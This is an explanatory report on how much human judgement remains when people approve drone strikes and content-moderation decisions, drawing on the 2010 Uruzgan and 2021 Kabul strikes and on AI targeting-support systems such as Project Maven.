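# Human-in-the-loop arrangements in drone targeting and content moderation: how much human judgement remains in practice

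## What it means to have a human in the loop

A human in the loop is a person whose authorisation an automated system needs before it can act. Engineers were using the phrase by 1965, when M. J. Pedelty's review of artificial intelligence for NASA divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. Officials later adopted it, and *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) collects examples. In one, a U.S. Army colonel discussing defences against small drones told reporters in 2021 that the military had no authority to take the human out of the loop. Social media companies make a similar claim about content moderation, the work of finding and acting on posts that break a platform's rules. They say that software does the first sorting and people back it up, but neither their claim nor the colonel's establishes how much the person decides.

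### In, on and out of the loop

A system with a human in the loop waits for a person's decision before it acts. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, has software that can recognise and track targets on its own. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final call to engage or abort. In content moderation, the equivalent is a filter that flags a post and does nothing more until a reviewer decides whether to remove it.

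With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, a drone that destroys incoming Russian drones in the air, does not need a person to approve each interception. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion piece, argues that waiting for approvals in a mass attack could lead to more deaths than letting the interceptor fire under rules that people set beforehand. A filter that deletes posts by itself also has a human on the loop if staff watch the deletions as they happen and can switch the filter off.

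When the human is out of the loop, nobody authorises the action, watches it or can intervene. Ukrainian intelligence puts Russia's V2U in this class. It is a loitering munition, a drone that carries a warhead, searches or waits over an area, and is destroyed when it hits its target. The V2U can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator. A platform does something comparable when its software blocks an upload that matches a list, no staff are watching and the user cannot appeal.

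These labels describe how a machine is operated, so the same machine can fall under different labels. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator "on the loop", but its customers reportedly run it with the operator in the loop. Aegis, a ship-defence system from the 1970s, has four levels of autonomy, and the commander can choose different levels for different kinds of threat.

### From first detection to last appeal

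A drone strike begins with a search, in which sensors or analysts detect something, work out where and what it is, and keep it in view. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* distinguishes deliberate targeting, where there is time to include the target in a plan, from dynamic targeting, for targets found too late for that. U.S. Department of Defense joint doctrine (2018) lists the dynamic steps as find, fix, track, target and engage. Someone must positively identify the target, and Italy attached a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016) insisting that in dynamic targeting this happen at the "fix" step. Military lawyers advise on the law of war and on the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when a unit may use force. Analysts estimate the collateral damage, meaning the harm to civilians and their property. For planned strikes, a U.S. Air Force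 instruction counts that estimate as part of target development, the second of six steps in the joint cycle; the commander's decision is the fourth. After the approval, a crew or an operator releases the weapon.

When a user uploads a post, a model called a classifier scores how closely it matches a category such as nudity or incitement. The platform sets a threshold, the score above which the software acts by itself or sends the post to a person. A common design has two thresholds. The software removes posts that score above the higher one, queues those between the two for human review, and leaves the rest up unless a user reports them. A reviewer compares each queued post with the platform's rules and removes it or leaves it up. If the user appeals, the platform reconsiders the decision, sometimes with a second reviewer and sometimes with more software.

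Because nobody can reverse a strike, armed forces do most of their reviewing before the weapon leaves the aircraft. An inquiry afterwards can establish what went wrong but cannot repair it. A platform can restore a post, and it does most of its human reviewing after the post has appeared or the filter has acted. This can still be too late, since a notice about a protest is of little use the week after the protest, and a threat that the filter missed may do its harm before anybody reads a report about it. But the stakes are much higher in a strike, and proposals for human control reflect this. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, would let software propose moderation decisions under compulsory human supervision, but for autonomous weapons they would use software only to support a person who makes the final determination.

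Drone operations also vary. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by AWS*, points out that armed forces have so far used autonomous weapons mainly against targets such as missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. An Octopus hitting another drone in mid-air is very different from a strike on a man in a street. Content moderation can provide evidence about how people behave when a machine gives them a stream of cases to check, but not about how much checking a strike requires.

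### Where the person stands

Whether a human is in the loop depends on where one draws the loop, according to *Principles into Practice*. In its example, a pilot finds an aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile, and fires an AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile. The missile flies to a set volume of air, turns on its own radar, picks up the aircraft and steers into it. The pilot is in the loop if the loop includes the decision to launch, but not if it covers only the missile's guidance.

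People define the loop very differently. DiNapoli cites Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO, who considers a person who gives only the initial order to be out of the loop. DiNapoli also cites James Baker, the author of *The Centaur's Dilemma*, who holds that a human is always in the loop because a human wrote the code and chose to deploy the machine. On Baker's reading, every system would have a human in the loop, even the V2U. The definitions above avoid this by limiting the loop to a single strike or a single removal.

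Even then, the person may be doing any of several jobs. *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (Davidovic, 2022) describes CODE, an American project for groups of drones that work together under one supervisor. On a search-and-destroy mission, the supervisor first draws a box on the map for the drones to search. When the drones find something, they send back a proposed classification, which the supervisor confirms. They then request authorisation to fire, and the supervisor accepts the plan of attack. Without the confirmation and authorisation steps, the system would be close to the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that searches an area fixed before launch and attacks any enemy radar it detects there. The people who launch a Harpy choose the search area and the type of target, but not the individual target.

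In content moderation, an employee who lowers a removal threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 may cause the removal of many thousands of posts without reading any of them. A reviewer working through the queue decides on posts one at a time, and an appeals reviewer reviews decisions already made. *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars*, an article in The Conversation, distinguishes the "policy loop", in which people write rules that a machine follows mechanically, from the "firing loop", in which people control each shot. A company that says people are involved in its removals could mean either kind of control.

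Davidovic doubts that the distinction matters morally. She sees no significant difference between using data to pick out one human target and using equally good data to draw a box and define the targets inside it. This argument depends on the data being equally good. A person who confirms a target can look at what is there now. A person who drew the box an hour ago relied on a prediction about who would be inside it, and that prediction gets worse over time and as more non-combatants enter the area. The data may be about equally good for radars or for warships at sea, but probably not for targets in a town.

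### Approval and judgement

The phrase "human in the loop" also sets no minimum standard for what the human does. The U.S. Army's C-RAM gun system detects, tracks and shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target but usually has very little time to do so, and a former operator whom DiNapoli quotes described the job as pressing the button that authorises the weapon. The operator is in the loop, but it is much less clear that they decide anything.

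In this report, *approval* is the act by which a person authorises a strike or a moderation decision, recorded in, for example, a log entry or signature, regardless of how much thought they gave it. *Human judgement* means that a person forms their own view of the relevant facts and is able to decide otherwise. Judgement mostly leaves no record, so the practical course is to ask whether the four conditions for it were present.

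The person needs relevant information beyond the machine's own output. For a strike, this might be a second sensor or a file on the building; for a post, it might be the conversation around it. Davidovic shows how even a careful developer can erode this condition. A system might identify legitimate targets better than people do, but the staff who test it stop trusting it whenever a target is beside something that looks like a school bus but isn't one. If the developer removes the misleading detail from the display, the staff agree with the machine and measured accuracy rises. The system may well be safer, but the operator now sees a picture that the developer has adjusted until operators agree with it.

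The person needs enough time to judge each target. According to The Cipher Brief, Avengers, a Ukrainian system that analyses drone and camera footage, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, and people validate the targets. At that peak rate, a new item arrives about every fifty seconds, day and night. One analyst working alone could do little more than click through them, but the load on each person depends on how many analysts share the work.

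The person in the loop needs the skill to assess the evidence they are given. For example, a moderator who cannot read the language of a post cannot assess it, even with the full text available.

The person also needs real authority to refuse. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) warn about "pseudo-options", where somebody only seems able to influence the system because the stop button does not work or others routinely disregard what the overseer does. Having a choice may also affect how people see their own role. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than participants who had one.

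These conditions draw on attempts to define *meaningful human control*, the disputed standard that people must understand and influence a use of force enough to be responsible for it. States have never agreed on a definition, and U.S. Department of Defense policy instead uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". DiNapoli compares the versions of four organisations, all of which ask in some form that the person understand the situation or the weapon. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control wants sufficient time for deliberation, the Center for a New American Security wants proper training, and all but the Center want a way to intervene.

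DiNapoli thinks the demand for intervention goes too far, since many states already use defensive weapons that leave little room for it. He would call control meaningful if a human can still understand and shape a system's outcomes, and he allows that people can do some of the shaping during design and testing. Davidovic adds that if a weapon works better without a person confirming each target, it is hard to justify requiring that confirmation on safety grounds. Both arguments concern which systems are acceptable, whereas the four conditions test only whether a person decided a given case. A system can fail them and still be lawful, or even safer than the alternative, but then its owner should not describe the result as a human decision.

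Meeting all four conditions doesn't guarantee that anyone exercised judgement either. An overseer who meets them can still be bored or careless, which is why Sterz and colleagues add self-control and fitting intentions to their own list. The best-known failure is *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or the lack of an alert, instead of checking for oneself.

### Accountability

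Institutions want a human in the loop partly so that somebody will answer for mistakes. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a military court or a parliamentary committee for a drone strike, and a regulator or a judge for a content removal.

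The forum can use an approval on file to identify and punish the person who gave it, but getting an explanation from that person is harder. An analyst who had a few seconds and only the machine's recommendation to go on can truthfully report that the system rated the target highly and that they pressed the button, but can give no other reasons.

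## How a strike by a remotely piloted drone is decided

A remotely piloted drone is an uncrewed aircraft that a crew flies from a distance, sometimes from another continent. The best known are the American Predator, which the U.S. Air Force retired in 2018, and the larger Reaper. The crew also release the weapons, but much of the deciding happens before they see the target. Ekelhof (2018) talked to more than fifty military practitioners and reported in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* that intelligence staff arguably do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting work.

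### From target list to missile

In a NATO campaign, the first decision is political. According to *NATO's Targeting Process* (Roorda, 2015), the alliance's council approves broad sets of targets, such as military leadership or supply depots, and hands them to the commander of the operation. Specialists called targeteers then select the particular people, vehicles and buildings within those sets that would best serve the commander's goals, and collect the information an attacker would need. They take the sets as given and mostly work from intelligence gathered by others.

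Staff then validate the target by checking that it fits the commander's goals, the law and the rules of engagement, and that the intelligence behind it is accurate and credible. They are supposed to distrust the intelligence file, but a validator who has only that file will find a contradiction in it more easily than a false report that agrees with everything else. Targets that pass go up the chain of command for approval, a step NATO calls nomination, and are placed on a list in order of priority. Planners then match a weapon to each target.

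The drone crew may not join until this stage. A Predator crew has a pilot, a sensor operator who runs the camera, and a mission intelligence coordinator who handles the text messages. Image analysts known as screeners watch the same video from another base and type what they see. Together, the crew and screeners must achieve positive identification. *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) reports that the American rules for Afghanistan defined this as "reasonable certainty" that the target is a legitimate military target. They accept without checking the reason they were given for watching a particular car or house. Video can show a man getting into a car, but it usually can't show that he is the man in the intelligence report.

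The unit that will carry out the strike reviews the analysts' collateral-damage estimate in more detail, considering the daily movements of civilians, the time of day, and how the munition's fragments will spread. The estimate covers only the people around the target and leaves out anyone the crew has already counted as a fighter, so it can't reveal a misidentification.

The military lawyer bases advice on other people's description of the facts, though the lawyer may also watch the video on the same screen as everyone else. The commander then has an identification, a damage estimate and a legal opinion. The estimate and the opinion both assume that the identification is right, so neither is an independent check on it.

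Once the commander approves, the crew receive clearance to fire. When they are supporting troops, a controller on the ground reads them a standard attack brief and gives the clearance. The pilot releases the missile, and the sensor operator holds a laser on the target to guide it. The crew can still notice a child walking into view, but they can't recheck the intelligence the strike is based on.

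*A choking(?) engine of war* (Danielsson and Ljungkvist, 2022) reports that a strike planned in this way normally takes 24 to 72 hours, and a dynamic one 24 hours or less. In practice, a dynamic decision can take only minutes. The paper also reports that phases often overlap in real operations and that staff skip some checks.

Strikes in self-defence are quicker still, because troops returning enemy fire don't need a higher authority to approve each attack. In Afghanistan a ground commander could also order a strike before any attack if he judged that somebody showed "hostile intent", meaning a threat of imminent force. Holder notes that since 2005 the American rules had not required an imminent threat to be immediate. The number of people who check a strike therefore depends a good deal on how the first officer describes the situation.

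### Named people and patterns of behaviour

Some strikes target a named person on a list. In Afghanistan the military called such people high-value individuals, and a ground commander needed extra clearance from the air operations centre in Qatar to order an attack on one.

In a signature strike, the attackers do not know the identities of the people they target. They infer that these people belong to an enemy group from what they do, where they go and whom they meet. The term became familiar from the CIA's strikes in Pakistan. The main risk in striking a named target is mistaking someone else for that person, and a signature strike adds the risk of misinterpreting the behaviour.

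A rule of this kind resembles a classifier, even though people apply it. Someone chooses a set of observable features, observers look for them on screen, and a strike becomes an option when enough are present. Holder finds three features in the Uruzgan strike described below: weapons, "military-aged males", and movement that looked tactical. That strike was officially self-defence, not a signature strike, but the reasoning had the same form. The threshold was "reasonable certainty", which nobody quantified.

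The rule fails, as a classifier does, when innocent people share the features it looks for. In a district where most men own a rifle, seeing a man with one adds very little evidence that he is a combatant. The labels can also do harm. The general who investigated Uruzgan recommended that the military stop using "military-aged male" because the term implied that all adult men were combatants.

People are usually given the job of applying the rule because they can notice something it leaves out, but they can also reinterpret what they see so that it meets the rule. Most classifiers give the same picture the same score every time, whereas a crew who want a strike may decide on a second look that a child is a teenager. How often such a rule is wrong is also hard to learn, because nobody may ever establish who the dead were.

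American presidents have themselves set the approval standard for strikes outside declared war zones. The Obama administration's 2013 guidance required near certainty that the target was present and that no non-combatants would be injured or killed. A redacted version became public only after the ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, sued in March 2015 for records of the targeted-killing programme. The first Trump administration replaced that guidance in 2017, and the Biden administration issued tighter rules in 2022. The second Trump administration reportedly loosened them in early 2025. As of October 2026, it is unclear what degree of certainty a strike outside a war zone requires or who must approve it.

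### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, U.S. Special Forces and Afghan troops landed near Khod, a village in Uruzgan province, southern Afghanistan, to look for a Taliban explosives factory. Intercepted radio traffic suggested that fighters were gathering to attack them. A few miles to the north, the crew of an American gunship had found vehicles driving towards the village. The crew could not establish that the vehicles were hostile, so they did not fire. When the gunship ran low on fuel, a Predator crew at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada took over watching the vehicles.

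The Predator crew watched for almost four hours. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* reconstructs those hours from the Army's investigation file of more than 2,000 pages. At 5:34 the pilot and the sensor operator thought they saw a rifle, and the screeners in Florida also reported a possible weapon. Two minutes later the screeners reported a child beside one of the vehicles, and then two. The sensor operator doubted that children would be out at that hour. The pilot complained that the screeners were quicker to call children than rifles, and passed the sighting to the controller at Khod as "possible children". By about 7:30 the crew were describing early teenagers, and after that a single adolescent. The controller answered that a twelve-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

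The crew also interpreted other observations as signs of a threat. When they saw no weapons, the pilot assumed that the men had hidden them under their clothes. After what looked like a scuffle at the back of a truck, he reported the possible use of human shields. The passengers stopped for dawn prayers, and a crew member took this as a sign that they were Taliban.

The description also became more urgent as it passed between units. The ground commander had asked for aircraft as a precaution, using the informal label "AirTIC" for a fight that might happen. By the time his request reached the helicopter base, it had become a "TIC" (troops in contact), meaning a unit already exchanging fire. The helicopter crews took off believing that soldiers they knew were about to be overrun.

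Shortly before seven, two jets flew over, and the vehicles turned west, away from Khod. The lead screener thought they were leaving the area. She messaged the crew twice, the second time to point out that the vehicles were too far from the troops to be flanking them. The crew's intelligence coordinator replied that it was too soon to tell, and nobody passed her view to the controller. One of her colleagues later told investigators that the crew's desire to engage targets interfered with their assessments. The pilot thought he had been cautious, since he saw protecting the troops on the ground as the safe choice.

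The crew's commanding officer argued that the ground controller had been leaning towards a strike before the Predator arrived, and Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)* finds some merit in this. Other people had started the account of events that the crew took up, but the crew added to it for hours and had the best view of anyone talking to the controller.

People at the Special Forces headquarters in Kandahar also had doubts. Captain Brad Cowan, a military lawyer, came in shortly after eight, asked how far the vehicles were from the troops, and was told nearly 13 kilometres. He advised that he saw no hostile act or hostile intent. He reasoned that if the screeners could make out a child on such poor video, the child must be fairly young, and that a few rifles meant little because everybody in the country had a weapon. He recommended a show of force instead of an airstrike.

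Meanwhile a colonel at Bagram, one level of command above Kandahar, had telephoned officers there to press for a strike. He believed that the vehicles were still approaching Khod, and later admitted that he had missed the direction marker on the video. An investigator estimated that the vehicles were about five and a half kilometres from the village when first seen and fifteen when the helicopters attacked. As a compromise, the officers at Kandahar decided to have other helicopters stop the vehicles so that soldiers could search them.

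The ground commander at Khod knew nothing about this plan or the scepticism in Kandahar. He had received further intelligence about two groups of fighters trying to join up, and he took the vehicles for one of them. He had the authority to order the attack himself, and he did. He insisted afterwards that he had reported his intention to Kandahar, but the investigators could not find the message. An officer on duty there testified that he would have stopped the strike had he known about it.

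At 8:46 two Kiowa helicopters destroyed all three vehicles. Salon's *American drones at fault in killing of Afghan innocents* (2010) recounts that the crews stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing, which suggested that women were present. Everyone in the vehicles was a civilian. Most were Hazaras, a group the Taliban had long persecuted, and they were travelling together for safety. Village elders named 23 dead. Army investigators identified only 15 or 16, but the Army paid compensation for 23.

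Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, blamed both the drone crew and the command posts. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) summarises his findings that the crew reported inaccurately and ignored or played down signs that the vehicles were not an attacking force. The command posts failed to give the ground commander the evidence and analysis that also suggested this. McHale found no breach of the law of war or the rules of engagement. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the coalition, reprimanded four officers and admonished two junior ones, both administrative penalties. McHale could not recommend discipline for an Air Force crew because his was an Army inquiry, so McChrystal asked the Air Force to conduct its own investigation.

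Holder thinks the crew were so occupied with meeting the criteria for a strike that they never considered that the passengers might not be insurgents. He does not think they knew they were watching civilians and lied about it. He concedes that one case cannot show how common such preoccupation is, but points out that the investigators, who criticised a great deal else, treated most of this behaviour as normal.

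### Kabul, 29 August 2021

The public record of the Kabul strike is much less detailed. On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a U.S. drone fired a Hellfire missile at a car that the drone's operators had linked to planners from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, had no connection to them. The missile killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The youngest was two, according to a list of names published by CIVIC, a group that campaigns to protect civilians.

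Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reports that his investigators interviewed 29 people and that the full report is classified. Observers had watched Ahmadi for eight hours. Said did not fault the original intelligence, but told reporters that the failure was probably in linking it to a specific house and car, according to Janes. Once observers had made that link, they saw each of Ahmadi's errands as the act of a suspected attacker. Said called this confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. He also found execution errors and communication breakdowns.

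Kaufman and Liebermann report in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* that there was evidence of children at the site two minutes before the launch, but those responsible for the strike did not notice it at the time. Two minutes might have been enough to call off the attack, but only if the observers had been looking for reasons not to fire. Said's recommendations reflect this. He wanted procedures against confirmation bias, better information sharing during operations, and a review of how units check for civilians before a strike.

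Because the report is secret, it is hard to establish who, if anyone, argued against the strike. U.S. Central Command began its own investigation shortly afterwards. According to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023), Central Command never completed that investigation, and the *Times* had to sue to obtain 66 redacted pages. Said found no violation of law and did not recommend criminal discipline. In December 2021 the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, accepted his commanders' advice to punish nobody.

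Said repeatedly warned reporters against generalising from this strike to others, because officers had decided on it under time pressure and while expecting another attack. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* replies that his own account raises questions about the methods behind the whole programme. Said is right about the pressure, since the last troops left the next day. But the Uruzgan ground commander had waited for hours, and McHale praised his patience. In both cases the observers spent most of the available time adding detail to a premise that nobody had tested.

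These two strikes provide a baseline for judging newer systems, including software that proposes targets. In both, people chose whom to kill. Dozens of people took part, many of them with live video and several with the power to object. Ten people died in one strike and up to 23 in the other. Extra observers help only if they can form their own view and that view reaches the person who gives the order.

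### The strikes that did not happen

Officers who defend this system can reply that layers of review also stop strikes, and the Uruzgan file supports them. The gunship crew held fire because it lacked positive identification. The commander of the Kandahar headquarters had sometimes refused Special Forces teams' requests for airstrikes on compounds. On the morning of the strike, the lawyer's advice had already moved the headquarters towards a search, and with a working link to Khod the passengers would probably have lived.

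Stricter rules seem to have saved lives on a larger scale as well. In July 2009 McChrystal issued a directive that tightened the conditions for airstrikes. Over the next twelve months, civilian casualties attributed to American and allied forces fell by 28 per cent, and deaths from airstrikes by more than 33 per cent, according to figures that Geographical Imaginations cites. Other things changed in the war that year, so the directive may not explain the whole decline.

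A reviewer's objection can also fail to stop a strike. In September 2009, near Kunduz in northern Afghanistan, two American jet crews saw crowds around two hijacked fuel tankers and proposed a show of force to scatter the people. The German commander declared "troops in contact", meaning that his forces were engaged with the enemy, though his garrison was ten kilometres away, and ordered the bombing. By the lowest estimate, it killed at least 60 civilians. A U.S. military file on a 2018 strike in Somalia, which The Intercept published, contains the instruction that everybody in the operations centre may speak up at any point. The instruction is sensible, but the Florida screener did speak up, and nobody in Nevada passed her message on.

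Successes are hard to compare with failures because a strike that somebody stops kills nobody and seldom prompts an inquiry. The military keeps some record of near misses. The Department of Defense study *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2010) set up a page for civilian-casualty incidents and "near-incidents", but on a classified network. Even the Uruzgan file became public only because the ACLU requested it and went to court. Holder, writing in 2021, called it the only public record of an armed drone's crew at work during a live operation. He wants states to release transcripts and video from uneventful operations too, to show how crews handle doubt when nothing goes wrong.

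## Software that proposes and ranks targets

In the Uruzgan and Kabul strikes, people found the targets by watching video for hours. Armed forces now collect far more video, satellite imagery and intercepted communications than their analysts can review, so software does much of the searching. Decision-support systems find, rank or recommend targets and leave the formal decision to a person. The best-known examples are the American system Maven and two Israeli systems, the Gospel and Lavender. With all three, the person usually becomes involved only after the software has produced a complete proposal.

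### From sensor data to a nomination

The first step is object detection, in which a model searches satellite images or video frames and marks the objects it recognises, usually with a confidence score. Katrina Manson, the journalist who wrote *Project Maven* (2026), described an early demonstration of such a tool in a Carnegie Endowment interview. It labelled objects in a James Bond chase through a market, with tags such as "motorbike" and "basket". These labels identify an object but not its owner or purpose.

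Data fusion then combines reports that seem to concern the same thing. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) gives the example of a radar that measures a vehicle moving at 45 miles per hour and a camera that measures one at 38. These may be two vehicles, or one vehicle that the sensors measured from different angles and with different delays. Older software decides between the two using rules that engineers wrote for each pair of sensors. Fusion also links phones to names and names to addresses, and a wrong link attributes one person's history to another.

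The third step is scoring. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* illustrates it with an invented case, though Airwars, which records civilian harm, says advanced armies already use the technology described. An army tracks every phone that enters a disused community centre. One phone sends a text that software translates as containing the words "launching soon", and telecoms records match the phone to a 30-year-old man called Christo. The system has already scored residents from one to ten on how likely they are to belong to the enemy force, based on their calls, social media contacts and locations recorded by cameras. It classifies anyone with a score of seven or more as an enemy, and Christo has a seven. An analyst who can't read the dialect gets three minutes to review the evidence, skips some of it and confirms the score.

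Finally, the software ranks the candidates and proposes ways to attack them. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) describes Maven as classifying targets, recommending weapons and generating strike packages. Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* describes a demonstration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, in which a detection moved straight into a "workflow" for commanders to consider. Stanley said that staff used to do this by hand across eight or nine separate systems. Those handovers were slow, but they meant that another person saw the target each time.

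Maven also helps evaluate strikes afterwards, according to Singh's *How AI is reshaping modern warfare*. An assessment that relies on the data used to nominate the target can repeat the original mistake and record the strike as a success.

### Choices made before the approver looks

Much of what the approver sees depends on earlier decisions by developers and commanders, including the choice of training examples. Maven's engineers first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays Manson's finding that the first generation detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times with less than 10 per cent. People are harder to label than trucks because a photograph doesn't show whether someone belongs to an armed group. Somebody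 has to decide who counts as a member before the model can learn to identify one.

Developers also choose the features, or let the model find them. Christo's score rises because about 30 per cent of his Facebook connections belong to the enemy force and he made six calls to its members in two weeks. The same could be true of a fighter's cousin or a man who sells bread to the garrison. Signature strikes have the same weakness, but the features now number in the dozens or hundreds, and the approver may not know which of them affected the score.

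Who ends up on the list also depends on the threshold, the score above which the model flags someone. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 adults in a city are fighters, and that a model flags 90 per cent of the fighters and only 1 per cent of everybody else. It flags 900 fighters and 990 civilians. More than half the people on its list are civilians because the city has so many more of them. A commander who wants more targets can lower the threshold, which adds both fighters and civilians. The approver sees the same screen as before, and can't tell from a score of seven how many earlier sevens were mistakes.

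The display leaves out some information. Davidovic thinks a conventional fusion system would probably show the reading from the sensor with the highest confidence, perhaps with a count of how many others agreed. An analyst who sees that three sensors agreed does not learn what the fourth one detected. A display also cannot include information that nobody collected, such as the fact that a family moved into the building last week.

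Engineers can test a software threshold against cases where they know the answer, though the value of the test depends on the quality of those cases. This is an advantage over the crews in the earlier examples, because nobody could test what a Predator crew meant by "reasonable certainty".

### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone video, with Google as its first AI contractor. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that more than 3,000 Google employees signed a protest letter in 2018 and that the company let the contract expire. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, later replaced Google. *AI at War* dates this to 2024, but *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) places it after Google withdrew in 2018.

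A Lawfare review of Manson's book describes special operators who found the early models useless and disconnected them. They later saw some value in the software, and during one live raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. More than half of its detections were still wrong. A tool with that record can be useful to an analyst who has time to check for false alarms, but it is much more dangerous when the user has to act on each alert.

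Maven has since grown from a set of detection models into a platform, the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. It shows drone, satellite, radar and text data on one screen and takes a target from detection to a proposed strike. Ukrainian forces received a basic version after Russia's invasion in 2022. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that snow, dense foliage and decoys hindered it, and that accuracy can fall below 30 per cent in desert like that of western Iraq. Military Times, using Defense Department data, puts accuracy at identifying objects at roughly 60 per cent. These percentages are hard to compare because a model can be much more accurate at identifying tanks in the open than people under trees.

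In February 2024 American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then the chief technology officer of U.S. Central Command, told Bloomberg that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify targets. One of the strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq, and the military later acknowledged killing him unintentionally. When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed, a spokesperson first said there was no indication it had been used at any point in the targeting, then said the military had no way of knowing whether this strike was among those Moore had described. If the second answer is right, the military can't tell which of its errors began with the software.

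Vice Admiral Whitworth, then director of the agency that runs Maven's image analysis, claimed that a team of 20 people using the system had outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He also put its capacity at 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. At that rate, either many people were working in parallel or most of the "decisions" were sorting done by the software.

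American forces used this capacity heavily in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. They hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and after three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to a Center for Strategic and International Studies estimate cited by Newsmax. International Business Times' *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War* reports that a Pentagon memo in March made Maven a "program of record", which gives it a lasting place in the military's plans and budget.

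### What Claude did inside Maven

Maven's detection models mark objects in pictures. Claude, a large language model from the American company Anthropic, reads and writes text, and it let staff question the system in ordinary language. Its use in Maven is well established, as is its removal after Anthropic refused to permit use in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* quotes a Pentagon spokesperson confirming that the department had stopped using the company's products. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in October 2026 that other models had already replaced Claude with no effect on operations. He named models from OpenAI, Google and xAI among the replacements.

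Claude's role in targeting is much less certain, because the accounts rest on unnamed sources. Several people familiar with American operations told Lyngaas that AI tools including Claude had sifted data and flagged potential targets for commanders. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI* relays a similar account from the BBC's unnamed sources. They said analysts' data went to Claude and other language models, which helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors.

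Military Times goes further and reports that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike, but it names no source. If the report is true, military lawyers start from a draft that already argues for the strike, and finding a flaw in that draft is harder than writing an opinion from the facts.

The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions", and Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands the forces fighting Iran, has promised that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. Both statements would still be true if all the unnamed sources were right, because Hegseth and Cooper were describing approval, and neither mentioned how much of each case the approver examines.

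### Barisha and Somalia

One of the few known strikes on a vehicle that Maven found took place in October 2019, on the night of the American raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Most American surveillance was directed at his compound near Barisha, a village in north-western Syria. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, writes that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. According to Barakat, the one survivor, the passengers were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. He lost his right arm, and two of his friends died. The U.S. military rejected his claim and has never released the results of a second review.

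The algorithm was correct in a narrow sense, since there was a vehicle where it reported one. If Barakat's account is right, the mistake was about what the vehicle was doing there, which a detector can't determine. But an alert during a raid also draws attention to an object that nobody was worried about a moment earlier, and people then have very little time to find an innocent explanation.

Shabibi also tried to measure Maven's effect across a whole campaign. According to Manson, the system reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in the two years before and after that date. Bot Mutiny summarises the figures.

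| Somalia, alleged U.S. strikes | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths rose faster than strikes, from about 0.39 per strike to 0.52. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19 or so.

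None of this shows that Maven caused the increase. Shortly before it arrived, the Trump administration had designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which relaxed the requirement of near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. It also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. Either change could raise both the number of strikes and the toll of each one. The Pentagon doesn't disclose which strikes used AI, so Shabibi could not compare strikes that used Maven with those that did not. There is also no similar campaign without Maven for comparison.

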